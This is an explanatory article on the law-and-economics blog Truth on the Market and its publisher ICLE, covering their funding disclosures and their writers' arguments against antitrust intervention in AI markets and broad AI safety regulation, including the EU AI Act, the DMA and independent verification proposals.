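# Truth on the Market and its commentary on artificial intelligence

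## The blog, its publisher and its writers on AI

Truth on the Market is a blog about antitrust and technology regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre in Portland, Oregon, runs the blog and employs most of its regular writers on AI. Since 2021 they have criticised the EU's AI Act, antitrust intervention in AI markets and broad safety rules for AI developers, often arguing that a rule can do the public more harm than it prevents.

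### From faculty blog to policy outlet

The blog began in January 2006 as a side project of junior law professors. Ambrogi (2006), in *Law Profs Launch Business Blog*, named five of them: Thom Lambert of the University of Missouri, Geoffrey Manne of Lewis & Clark, Keith Sharfman of Rutgers, William Sjostrom of Northern Kentucky University and Joshua Wright of George Mason University. A sixth contributor wrote under a pseudonym. The founders promised commentary on law, business and economics, as well as football, smoking bans and processed cheese, in their launch statement, which a fellow law professor reposted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Truth On the Market Blog*. The current writers describe their field as business law, centred on antitrust, technology regulation and industrial organisation (the economics of how firms compete).

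Manne is the link between the blog and its publisher. According to a Federalist Society biography, he took leave from teaching between 2006 and 2009 to develop Microsoft's academic outreach programme in law and economics. He later founded the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) and is still its president. ICLE keeps the blog's posts back to 2006 on its own website, and the two have held events under both names. However, the writers insist that each post is the work of its author alone, so a post by an ICLE employee is not formally an ICLE position.

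ICLE's legal name is International Policy Network. Its tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *International Policy Network*, show that Manne became president on 24 December 2018 and that revenue rose from about $366,000 that year to $2.25 million in 2019 and $7.37 million in 2024. ICLE was publishing studies well before 2018, so the first jump probably reflects a move into a different legal entity more than sudden growth. Contributions made up 96% of the 2024 revenue. Salaries and executive pay took $2.9 million, nearly half of that year's spending, so the blog that professors wrote in their spare time now has a publisher with paid staff.

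### Who pays, and what the writers disclose

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says it accepts no government grants, does no contract research, and draws its support from affiliated institutions, "industry partners" and individuals. The disclosures page of Truth on the Market lists fifteen companies and trade associations that have supported ICLE or still do, including Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google, Intel, SpaceX and Verizon. The list is expressly incomplete, has no date or amounts, and does not separate past donors from present ones. Amazon, Google and Facebook's parent company all build AI models, so posts on competition in AI bear directly on the interests of firms that have funded the writers' employer. The page also records that Manne's work for Microsoft included antitrust questions.

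Each author decides which relationships to disclose and how. The policy covers regular paid relationships, but not university posts, publishing contracts, travel expenses or small honoraria. The writers reject the word "conflicts" for what they list. They argue that their academic records show views formed over many years, and that none of them has changed a view for money, though they concede this might mean only that "no one has yet offered us enough to do so." That is a fair answer to the charge that their opinions were bought, but it does not address the milder worry that donors can choose writers who already agree with them, and that the money then affects how much those writers publish and how widely their work is read.

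Outside reporting has concentrated on Google. Salon's *Google's insidious shadow lobbying* (2015) discussed a paper that Wright wrote for ICLE about search engines' references to their own content. Wright found no indication that the differences between engines harmed consumers, and disclosed that ICLE had received support from Google. By Salon's count, Manne had contributed to at least eight white papers endorsing Google's policy positions. *Google Academics Inc*, a wider survey by an advocacy group called the Google Transparency Project, identified 329 papers from 2005 to 2017 with some Google funding behind them, whether paid to the academics or to their institutions. In two-thirds of cases, the academics did not disclose the funding.

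InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, used tax filings to trace three donations to ICLE: $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, and in 2022 $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The Koch donation was about 12% of the contributions ICLE reported on its tax return for 2021, and the other two together were under 5% of those for 2022. For most of the money, then, the amount each donor gave is not public. The directory's editors also write that ICLE does not disclose its donors, which is too strong, because the blog's own page names donors.

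### Posts, series and symposia

Besides individual posts, the editors of Truth on the Market run several standing series, which the site menu describes. Daniel Gilman writes the Antitrust at the Agencies Roundup on enforcement news. He is a former attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Eric Fruits covers telecommunications in the Telecom Hootenanny. Guests write about competition and regulation around the world in the Global Voices Forum. In Business as Usual, people from business and finance write about antitrust and their own decisions. We Are What We Read is for discussing scholarship.

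For a symposium, the blog instead invites a group of scholars to write on one theme. Truth on the Market and ICLE, for example, held one on agricultural and biotech mergers over three weekdays in spring 2017.

Truth on the Market seems never to have held a symposium on AI. The nearest thing is *Antitrust Statutorification*, the closing post of a symposium about a book. It is filed under "AI & Big Data" but discusses five antitrust bills on digital platforms then before Congress. The blog uses that category loosely. In one run of twelve posts, from 2021 to early 2023, two deal with AI legislation, and most of the rest concern privacy law, data transfers, patents, mergers and the FTC. The blog has covered AI mainly because particular writers are interested in it.

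### The writers and their subjects

Kristian Stout has covered the widest range of AI topics. Stout is ICLE's director of innovation policy and once sat on a broadband advisory committee of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. Stout's *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act* (2024) is about the Act's treatment of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) is about safety proposals.

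Manne and Dirk Auer, ICLE's director of competition policy, approach AI through antitrust. Their post *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, which the blog files under AI, is about the influence of dystopian thinking on competition policy. In July 2024 they joined Stout and two ICLE competition scholars, Lazar Radic and Mario Zúñiga, in advising the US Justice Department on AI markets through the *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. Mikolaj Barczentewicz, another regular contributor from ICLE, is a senior scholar of innovation policy, the area Stout directs.

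Alden Abbott is the main writer on AI from outside ICLE's staff. He is a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, and a former general counsel of the FTC. His *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) presents a law-journal article on whether control of data keeps new firms out of AI. Satya Marar, also at Mercatus, holds a fellowship in AI and competition.

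The "Guest Contributors" heading on Truth on the Market's author list does not reliably show who belongs to ICLE. Abbott and Marar are in the main list, while Ian Adams, ICLE's executive director, is among the guests. Some guests are outsiders, and several disagree with the house view on antitrust. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and the economists Steven Salop and Hal Singer have argued for stronger enforcement. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, is closer to ICLE's outlook. However, ICLE's staff and Abbott write the blog's principal AI posts, so readers mostly see opposing arguments as those writers describe them.

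The blog's AI subjects changed as policy did. In April 2021, within days of the European Commission's proposal for an AI law, it published *What You Need to Know About the EU's New AI Regulation*, and a later post discussed the compromise text. The blog began covering chatbots in 2023. *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* began a planned series on the law's details early in 2024, when the Act was close to adoption, and Stout's piece on general-purpose models and copyright followed in March. Competition was the other theme that year, as antitrust agencies began asking whether the largest technology firms would dominate AI as well.

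In the spring of 2026 the blog was still covering both themes, along with a newer one. Abbott wrote on data in April. In May, Stout discussed an essay by Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on how to reconcile scepticism about regulation with dangerous AI capabilities in areas such as cyber operations and biosecurity. The post also examined independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to check whether AI developers meet safety standards.

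### Law and economics, and the cost of errors

Law and economics is the study of how legal rules affect incentives, costs and welfare. A scholar in this field who is assessing a proposed duty on AI developers asks how it would change what developers, users and rivals do, and what those changes would be worth. Henry Manne, Geoffrey Manne's father, was one of the field's founders, along with Ronald Coase, Richard Posner and Guido Calabresi. He set up the first academic centre devoted to it in 1973. ICLE dedicates its work to him and to the economist Armen Alchian.

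The school usually judges antitrust questions by consumer welfare, roughly what buyers gain or lose through prices, quality and choice. One post in the blog's AI category traces this standard in American law to *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), in which the Supreme Court called antitrust "a consumer welfare prescription."

Much of the blog's writing on AI concerns when a rule should take effect. Ex ante regulation binds a firm before any harm has occurred. Since March 2024, for example, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" to follow a fixed set of duties, whether or not anyone has shown that a given practice does damage. Under ex post law, a court hears a negligence or antitrust claim after the event, when it can examine the facts. The Mercatus Center's version of the article behind Abbott's post, *Is Data Really a Barrier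 to Entry?*, favors the ex post approach for generative AI, on the view that existing antitrust remedies can deal with abuses of market power.

A regulator who acts early has to guess which products will turn out harmful. Courts can order compensation after harm occurs, but the firm may not be able to pay, and some injuries can't be repaired.

Error-cost reasoning is a way of choosing between rules. Any rule will sometimes forbid good conduct and sometimes allow bad conduct. For each rule, the probability of each mistake is multiplied by its cost, and the results are added. The better rule is the one with the smaller total.

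Suppose 100 firms each want to release an AI product. Ninety of the products are good, each worth $10 million to the public, and ten are bad. A regulator proposes a test before release that would fail one good product in five and pass one bad product in five. The test would keep 18 good products off the market, a loss of $180 million, and let two bad ones through. With no rule, the public would get all 90 good products but suffer the full harm from all ten bad ones. Under ex post liability, all 100 products would go on sale, and we can assume the courts would stop each bad one after it had done half its damage. The example leaves out legal fees, the cost of running the test and mistaken lawsuits.

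| Harm from each bad product | Test before release | No rule | Liability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $220 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| $30 million | $240 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| $100 million | $380 million | $1,000 million | $500 million |

If *H* is the harm from one bad product, in millions of dollars, the test costs the public 180 + 2*H*, having no rule costs 10*H*, and liability costs 5*H*. The test costs less than having no rule when *H* is above 22.5. Liability is the cheapest of the three when *H* is below 60, and the test is the cheapest when *H* is above 60.

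So error-cost reasoning does not by itself favour leaving firms alone. Depending on the estimates, it can support either lawsuits after the fact or licensing beforehand. Those estimates are hard to make for AI, because nobody can count the people who would have used a product that a regulator blocked, and there is no record of past disasters from which to estimate the harm from the next one. The figures in the liability column also depend on the generous assumption that courts can step in halfway. If the harm comes all at once, courts stop none of it, and the loss under liability is as large as with no rule, except to the extent that the threat of a lawsuit made the firm more careful.

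In comments to regulators on AI, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) defends the consumer welfare standard in antitrust, partly because a fairly clear test keeps error costs down and makes it harder for rivals to use the law for private gain. ICLE staff accept that defining AI markets wrongly could lead to too much enforcement or too little, but they consider too much the bigger threat at present. That is an estimate about how AI markets work, and its soundness depends on the evidence about whether new firms can still enter them.

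## The case against antitrust intervention in AI markets

Competition authorities fear that AI will strengthen the firms that already lead in search, social media and cloud computing. In their theory, a service with many users collects data on what people ask and which answers they accept. The developer uses that data to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Economists call this loop a data network effect. A newcomer with few users cannot start it, so the leader's data becomes a lasting barrier to entry and expansion. The largest firms also own much of the computing power that training requires, and they control the phones and browsers through which people would find a rival's product.

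*Don't Believe the Hype on Competition and AI*, published by Truth on the Market in August 2024, quoted regulators' warnings about competition in AI, which its ICLE writers tried to refute. The FTC had told the US Copyright Office that AI's growing importance "may further lock in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms". Jonathan Kanter, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, had said that network and feedback effects "may enable dominant firms to control these new markets". In July 2024 both agencies, the European Commission and the British competition authority jointly warned that large firms could also use investments and partnerships to neutralise start-ups.

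### The charge of dystopian thinking

Much of the blog's case against intervention predates ChatGPT. In September 2021, Manne and Auer argued that competition scholars tend to treat each new technology as an unprecedented threat, a habit they called "antitrust dystopia". They also described "antitrust nostalgia", the assumption that a departure from familiar business practice will probably harm competition.

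Manne and Auer's main example is Microsoft. In the 1990s, critics expected the company to use Windows to take over the markets growing up around the internet. In January 2009, about 94% of internet traffic still came from Windows computers. Just over a decade later the share was about 31%, and Android had overtaken Windows. Manne and Auer credit the market more than the courts for this decline, because the remedies against Microsoft were weak. They add that if enforcement did restrain Microsoft, existing law was strong enough and needs no reform. Since they draw the same conclusion either way, the case cannot test whether such markets correct themselves. The correction was also slow, which mattered to anyone who had to buy from Microsoft or compete with it in the meantime.

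A record of failed forecasts is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not refute the loop. To do that, the blog has to show that one of its links does not hold.

### Copying, expertise and quality

Manne and Auer argue that because data is information, one firm can use it without using it up, and copying it costs almost nothing. They infer that a firm will find it very hard to keep others from using its data. The first two claims are right, but the third does not follow. Radsch's *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026) describes how firms do keep others out. X restricted AI developers' access to its users' posts, and Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaks its terms of service. Reddit made $60 million deals with OpenAI and Google, and after the Google deal it blocked other search engines from indexing its site. Abbott's 2026 post also depends on firms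 being able to exclude others. He opposes forced sharing because it would weaken the incentive to collect and clean data, which is strongest when a firm can withhold the result.

Radsch's evidence on data that AI developers buy, however, partly supports the blog. Radsch, who directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, found that exclusive contracts between content owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare", and thinks licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as they remain so. Radsch worries more about terms with a similar effect, such as a licence that ties a publisher to one firm's cloud service.

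Manne and Auer also argue that expertise is scarcer than data. Google won in search with a single query box and a better way of ranking pages. Facebook overtook MySpace despite having less data, and had 300 million users by the time it first made a profit. On this account, critics have cause and effect backwards, because good products generate the data.

That fairly describes how platforms start, but the loop concerns what happens once they are large. Stucke (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, uses findings from the federal case in which a court held that Google had illegally monopolised search. Google collects as much data on queries and clicks in 13 months as Microsoft would in 17.5 years.

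The August 2024 writers reply that data has diminishing returns, meaning that past some point more of it adds little, so having enough matters more than having the most. They cite a literature review by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data. But diminishing returns alone do not close a gap. Suppose a service's quality rises by one point each time its data doubles. Each extra point then takes twice as much data as the last, yet a firm with sixteen times its rival's data is still four points ahead, however much data the two have. The gap closes only if quality levels off. Quality may well level off for common searches, but rare ones are harder. In one week's sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google or Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

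The same writers object to calling data a barrier to entry. They argue that firms use data to improve their products, so anyone who calls data a barrier must call every improvement a barrier too. This is a good argument against punishing a firm for having data. It is weaker when an agency is judging a merger or an exclusive contract, because the agency can consider a data advantage without treating improvement as an offence.

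Abbott puts more weight on quality. A small, well-chosen collection can be worth more than a huge mixed one, and different products need different data. A legal assistant needs statutes, cases and a law firm's own documents, while a factory's system needs records from the factory's machines. Developers can also reduce the amount of data they need by training an existing model further on a narrow field, having a small model learn from a larger one, using model-generated examples (synthetic data), or letting the model look up documents when a user asks a question.

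This is persuasive for specialised products. For general chatbots, Radsch and Stucke each dispute one of the techniques. Radsch points out that good synthetic data comes from good models, whose makers first needed large amounts of human data. Stucke objects that a chatbot can answer questions about recent events only by consulting a search engine, a step called grounding, and that Google has the best engine. Google declined OpenAI's request for a partnership on grounding. OpenAI has since had to build its own search index because of quality problems with outside suppliers. In 2020 Google estimated that replicating its search infrastructure would cost Apple about $20 billion.

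Stucke's own demonstration is weaker evidence than the court's figures. In October 2025 Stucke asked three chatbots to assess a blog post that mentioned the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk the month before. ChatGPT and Claude called the mention an error, and only Google's Gemini got it right. One prompt to each chatbot cannot show whether ChatGPT and Claude searched a worse index or did not search at all.

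User feedback may matter more in future than it has so far. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' reactions, the link in the loop that Truth on the Market doubts most. Such training would benefit the developers with the most chatbot users, who are not necessarily the old incumbents.

### Newcomers and open-weight models

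OpenAI's rise is the blog's best evidence that data-rich incumbents do not always win. Google and Meta had far more data and years of AI research, but ChatGPT had almost 70% of the market for "AI tools" in June 2024, according to the August 2024 post. Midjourney, Dall-E and Stable Diffusion, none of them a Google or Meta product, led in image generation. OpenAI's rise does not show whether it is now safe from newcomers itself, and enforcers tend to suspect dominance when a firm has a 70% share. By 2026 Radsch was listing OpenAI among the dominant firms, alongside Google, Microsoft and Meta.

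The blog's contributors also cite open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as a source of competition. The August 2024 piece quotes Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thought that two or three good open models could be enough to constrain the commercial ones. Abbott cites two figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The cost of running a system at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. On some benchmarks, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Abbott reasons that if incumbents' data were decisive, the gap would have widened or at least held steady.

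Both figures were more than a year old when he published them, and the second ends at a point that favors his argument. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

Several newer studies measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open-weight models on one index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same scores. The research group Epoch AI averages the lag on its own capability index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied a similar measure to cybersecurity.

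| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best US open-weight model, same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private test data | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

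The lag has not clearly grown or shrunk, which by Abbott's test counts in favour of the data theory. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average at three months.

It is a poor test, however. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the leading closed models, are newcomers that started without a platform's data. Their lead over open-weight developers could come from money and computing power rather than data. A rival three or four months behind also still puts pressure on prices. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September was three index points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much. This competition helps buyers less if they need the newest capabilities,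 since closed models held the top four places in Mozilla's ranking and open ones the next four.

Few firms compete at the top. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models and calls the use of open models "brutally concentrated" too. Market shares could look different from these counts and rankings. Some of the competition from open models comes from large firms themselves. The August 2024 writers named xAI, Meta and Google as suppliers of free models, and the leading US open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's. Athey's constraint therefore depends partly on such companies continuing to publish their models.

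### Computing power, alliances and distribution

The argument from copying does not work for computing power, because nobody else can use a chip while it is training one firm's model. Careful selection can make up for having less data, but not for having fewer chips, at least at the frontier. Abbott accepts that training the best models takes heavy investment, but replies that a high cost is not in itself an unlawful barrier. This is legally correct, but it does not make entry any easier. He also says that competition can thrive in applications even where another layer of the industry is concentrated, which is true as long as the firms in that layer do not favour their own products or partners. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a 2026 ICLE white paper, concedes that cloud services "remain highly concentrated".

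New AI firms have often obtained computing power through alliances with large ones. OpenAI, the blog's favourite example of successful entry, has depended on an incumbent, Microsoft, which put $13 billion into it.

The August 2024 piece argues that these alliances pose little danger because the large firms hold minority stakes without control. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, then valued at $18.4 billion, and received no board seat. Microsoft's $16 million stake in the French developer Mistral was under 1%. The piece is less certain about Inflection AI, where Microsoft hired two of the three founders and paid $620 million for non-exclusive rights to sell access to the company's model. It concedes that this might give Microsoft some limited control.

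The antitrust scholar John Kirkwood set out six ways in which such alliances could do harm:

- The large firm has a competing product of the start-up's dropped.
- Either partner slows or redirects its research to avoid competing with the other.
- The partners collude on prices.
- The start-up refuses to supply the large firm's rivals, or raises their costs.
- The large firm uses the start-up's technology to gain power in a new market.
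- Together they hold down the pay of specialised staff.

Several of these need no formal control. For example, Amazon could press Anthropic to withhold its best model from a smaller cloud company because Anthropic needs Amazon's money and chips.

Kirkwood knew of no alliance that had killed a product or led to collusive price rises, and accepted that material harm was "not yet demonstrable". But slower research is hard to detect without a company's internal documents, and an agency usually has to investigate to get those. The blog's demand for evidence is reasonable before a lawsuit, but if agencies had to meet it before investigating, they would seldom find any. Other scholars in the same ProMarket symposium disagreed with Kirkwood. Vivek Ghosal considered the market competitive enough to make investigations unnecessary, and Matt Perault saw a bigger threat in regulation that burdens start-ups.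 Abbott also warns about that burden, because large firms can absorb fixed compliance costs more easily. Yet he wants agencies to scrutinise exclusive contracts and purchases of promising rivals, so he and Kirkwood do not disagree by much.

The investments have grown since 2024. ICLE's white paper cites an April 2026 report that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, ten times the Amazon investment the blog had discussed.

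Distribution is a separate issue. Most people carry one phone, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) points out, so the firm that controls its operating system can decide which assistants work well on it. On Android, Google lets only Gemini use the gesture that summons an assistant, read what is on the screen, and act inside other apps. A rival with excellent data would still lack these abilities. ChatGPT found a huge audience without them, but they matter more as assistants move from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

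### The Digital Markets Act and AI

In the EU, this dispute matters for the scope of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Its duties for gatekeepers apply only to services on a fixed list, which includes search engines, web browsers and virtual assistants. If Google builds AI into a listed service, the duties that already apply to that service cover the AI too. A company whose only product is a standalone chatbot falls outside the DMA unless the Commission can classify the chatbot under one of the listed categories.

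The European Commission concluded in its first review of the Digital Markets Act, in April 2026, that it was too early to change the law. *The DMA's AI Dilemma*, published on Truth on the Market on 29 April, judged the Commission "both right and wrong". The Act may be flexible enough for AI inside the gatekeepers' own products, but it does not clearly cover new firms.

ICLE argues in its white paper that lawmakers designed the Act for platforms with strong network effects, captive users and products of their own to favour. Someone who uses a chatbot gains little directly from its other users, and a new AI firm may have nothing of its own to favour. Yet an assistant that searches, compares and buys on a person's behalf could become a gateway that sellers cannot avoid. Waiting may let such a firm entrench itself, but if the Commission adds chatbots to the list now, it may fix the rules before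 anyone knows how the market works. ICLE would prefer a separate competition framework for AI, and warns against imposing ex ante duties before the market has settled.

Goehsl (2026) sees the same gap in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* and proposes two ways to close it. Lawmakers could write a general definition of the services the DMA covers, or let the Commission add new ones, an approach modelled on the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. ICLE has a good objection to simply lengthening the list, because many of the DMA's duties concern firms that favour their own products. But its researchers advise policymakers to act "early, but not too early" without offering a test for when the market has settled, which in practice leaves the Commission waiting.

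The white paper is also hard to reconcile with the blog's distrust of ex ante rules, because it cites the DMA itself as a reason Google's position is less worrying than it looks. The Commission is using the Act to open Android's features to rival assistants and to make Google share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search. These measures address two of the obstacles that the blog's arguments about data do not rule out. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a Bruegel working paper, supports the draft Android measures as well targeted. The Commission may turn to computing power next. It has signalled that the Act's duties may need "targeted changes" for cloud services, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*.

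## How the blog answers AI risk and safety proposals

The blog's competition writers can argue that a dominant firm will eventually lose its position, but competition can't undo the harms that safety proposals address, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or an engineered disease. Opposing these proposals therefore requires a different argument, which Stout made most fully in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* in May 2026.

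Stout agrees that AI is risky but adds, "So are electricity, aviation, pharmaceuticals, and teenagers with driver's licenses." In Stout's view, the harder question is which capability, in whose hands and under what conditions, leads to harm, and a good rule targets that combination. The hammer in the title stands for a rule that applies to AI as a whole.

Stout wrote the post in response to a Dean Ball essay and accepts both its case against broad ex ante regulation and its worry about cyber operations and biosecurity. But Stout argues that people debate AI as a single thing to govern when it is a system of layers. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a bank's security team or a thief. A rule against the model stops both of them, but a rule about access or use can restrict the thief while still letting the security team use the model.

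Stout's comparisons support this argument less than they seem to, because aircraft makers and drug companies need official approval before they sell anything, and the teenagers had to pass a test to get their licences. Stout could reply that each of those regimes covers a defined product or activity, and that no agency licenses "chemistry". That is a fair defence, but the dispute then depends on whether lawmakers can define the dangerous part of AI well enough to regulate it.

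### A law for spreadsheets

The blog's writers first raised that problem about the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft banned some uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones and required labels on others, such as chatbots. Pilkington (2021), in *What You Need to Know About the EU's New AI Regulation*, objected that the categories were so vague that they could cover harmless software. The draft banned harmful "subliminal techniques" without defining them, so the ban might have covered the way TikTok selects videos. The draft also required the data behind high-risk systems to be "free of errors", a standard few large datasets meet. People had to be able to understand and override such systems, which could rule out the most sophisticated ways of running an electricity grid. Because fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, Pilkington expected firms to avoid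 anything that might break the rules.

The best example is in Barczentewicz's *EU's Compromise AI Legislation Remains Fundamentally Flawed* (2022). A school writes an Excel macro that checks whether an applicant's postcode lies in its catchment area. The EU draft's definition of AI, quoted in the Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets The AI* (2021), covered software that used any listed technique and could produce "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The list included logic-based approaches, so the macro counted as AI. Because it helped decide who got a place, it was also high-risk. The school would have needed a quality management system, technical documentation, audit logs, a conformity assessment, a formal declaration and an entry in an EU database. National governments proposed a narrower definition in November 2021 but kept the list of techniques, and Barczentewicz concluded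 that it was still "an all-software law".

Barczentewicz was right about the draft, and lawmakers later fixed much of the problem. They borrowed the final definition from the OECD, as the Global Governance Institute's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes, and recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The macro should therefore fall outside the definition. This weakens his broader claim that any definition of AI will cover too much or too little. Every legal category does that to some extent, and lawmakers can replace a bad definition with a better one.

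Stout, Albrecht and colleagues at ICLE took the broader claim further in *ICLE AI Accountability Policy Comments* (2023), a filing to a US agency that cites his post. They called the mistake "regulatory overaggregation" and compared AI to photography. They argued that nobody needs a code for all cameras because ordinary laws already deal with secret filming and burglary. The comparison works as long as AI, like a camera, does harm only when someone uses it against another person.

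### Systemic risk and the Hand formula

The final AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Stout pointed out in March 2024 that the term has little to do with its meaning in finance, a cascade of failures. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

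Stout compared the category to the Hand formula, a test for negligence from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* Under the formula, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a monitoring system that would stop criminals from using its chatbot to rob banks. Without the system, there is a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. *PL* is $5 million, more than the system costs, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't buy it. At a 0.1% chance, *PL* would be $500,000 and the developer could reasonably decline. Small harms can also add up to $5 million in expected damage, for example if a chatbot's mistakes cost a million users an average of $5 each. Stout sees this adding up of small harms in the Act's concern with scale.

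The Act's definition of systemic risk resembles the Hand formula less closely than Stout suggests. It has rough counterparts to *P* (the probability of harm) and *L* (the size of the loss) but none to *B* (the burden of precautions), so a model can pose a systemic risk however burdensome the precautions are. But Stout's main criticism is that the Act presumes risk wherever a large general-purpose model operates, while a court applies the Hand formula to one party in one situation.

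Lawmakers usually pick out such models by how much computation went into training them. Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, though a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put before the US Congress in July 2026, has its first trigger at 10²⁶. Here is how that trigger would sort three imaginary models, if the same $2 million precaution were available for each:

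| Model | Training operations | Expected harm (*PL*) | Negligent without the precaution? | Above the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1% of $500 million = $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Translator of novels | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1% of $10 million = $100,000 | No | Yes |
| Hacking tool | 10²⁴ | 2% of $500 million = $10 million | Yes | No |

The trigger treats the translator like the chatbot and misses the hacking tool, because it measures neither the probability of harm nor its size.

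But courts estimate those two numbers after an accident, if they can estimate them at all, whereas a developer can count operations before anyone has used the model. A crude trigger is a sensible way to decide who must file a report, since a needless report is a small burden, but a poor way to decide whose model to ban. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this difference. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, computation alone determines which developers must publish reports on their models and report incidents. Only developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly independent audit. Revenue doesn't measure danger either, but the test spares small firms the more expensive requirements.

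Stout feared that systemic risk would become "a significant lever" for EU regulators and wanted them to block products only on evidence of tangible harm, but conceded that much would depend on how they applied the law. Regulators have had that lever since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

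### Independent verification

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want outside checks on AI developers without having civil servants design the models. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to develop the idea, describes how it would work. A government sets the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed private experts compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers who volunteer for the checks gain public trust and a clearer legal position.

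Stout finds this partly appealing because the scheme works through incentives and uses expertise that governments lack. In simulations, verification also seems to push firms to deal with underlying problems instead of just protecting themselves. But verifiers need licences, access to company secrets, and the authority to demand information and withdraw certificates. Stout argues that the scheme therefore starts as a market but ends up as state oversight with a new set of intermediaries.

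The FRONTIER Act bears this out, since it requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit and has the Commerce Department license the auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball works, notes that the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or deployment if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Ball shares some of Stout's unease about where such schemes lead. When President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for voluntary government testing of frontier models, Ball called it a mistake that was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. People who want public authority over AI developers would not see Stout's observation as an objection, because for them state power is the purpose of the bill.

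Stout's worry about money is harder to answer. Developers would pay the verifiers who judge them, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies. According to Transformer, an earlier draft of the bill had each developer hire its own verifier. A government can revoke a lax verifier's licence, but only after it notices the problem. It could also assign verifiers, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

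Stout also doubts that legal categories are precise enough to audit against. The bill's sponsors have tried to supply a precise one. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, they define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. This sets a minimum for *L*, the size of the loss in the Hand formula. The verifier would still have to judge *P*, the probability of the loss, and nobody has a settled method for that.

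It is also unsettled how much a verdict would matter. Under the earlier draft, verifiers would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it followed its own rules. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would make companies obey. But the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. Congress has not passed the bill.

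Stout's most fundamental objection is that IVOs assess whole systems, and reassess them whenever they change, even though the danger comes from people misusing particular capabilities. The objection depends on whether misuse is the main danger.

### Watching the door

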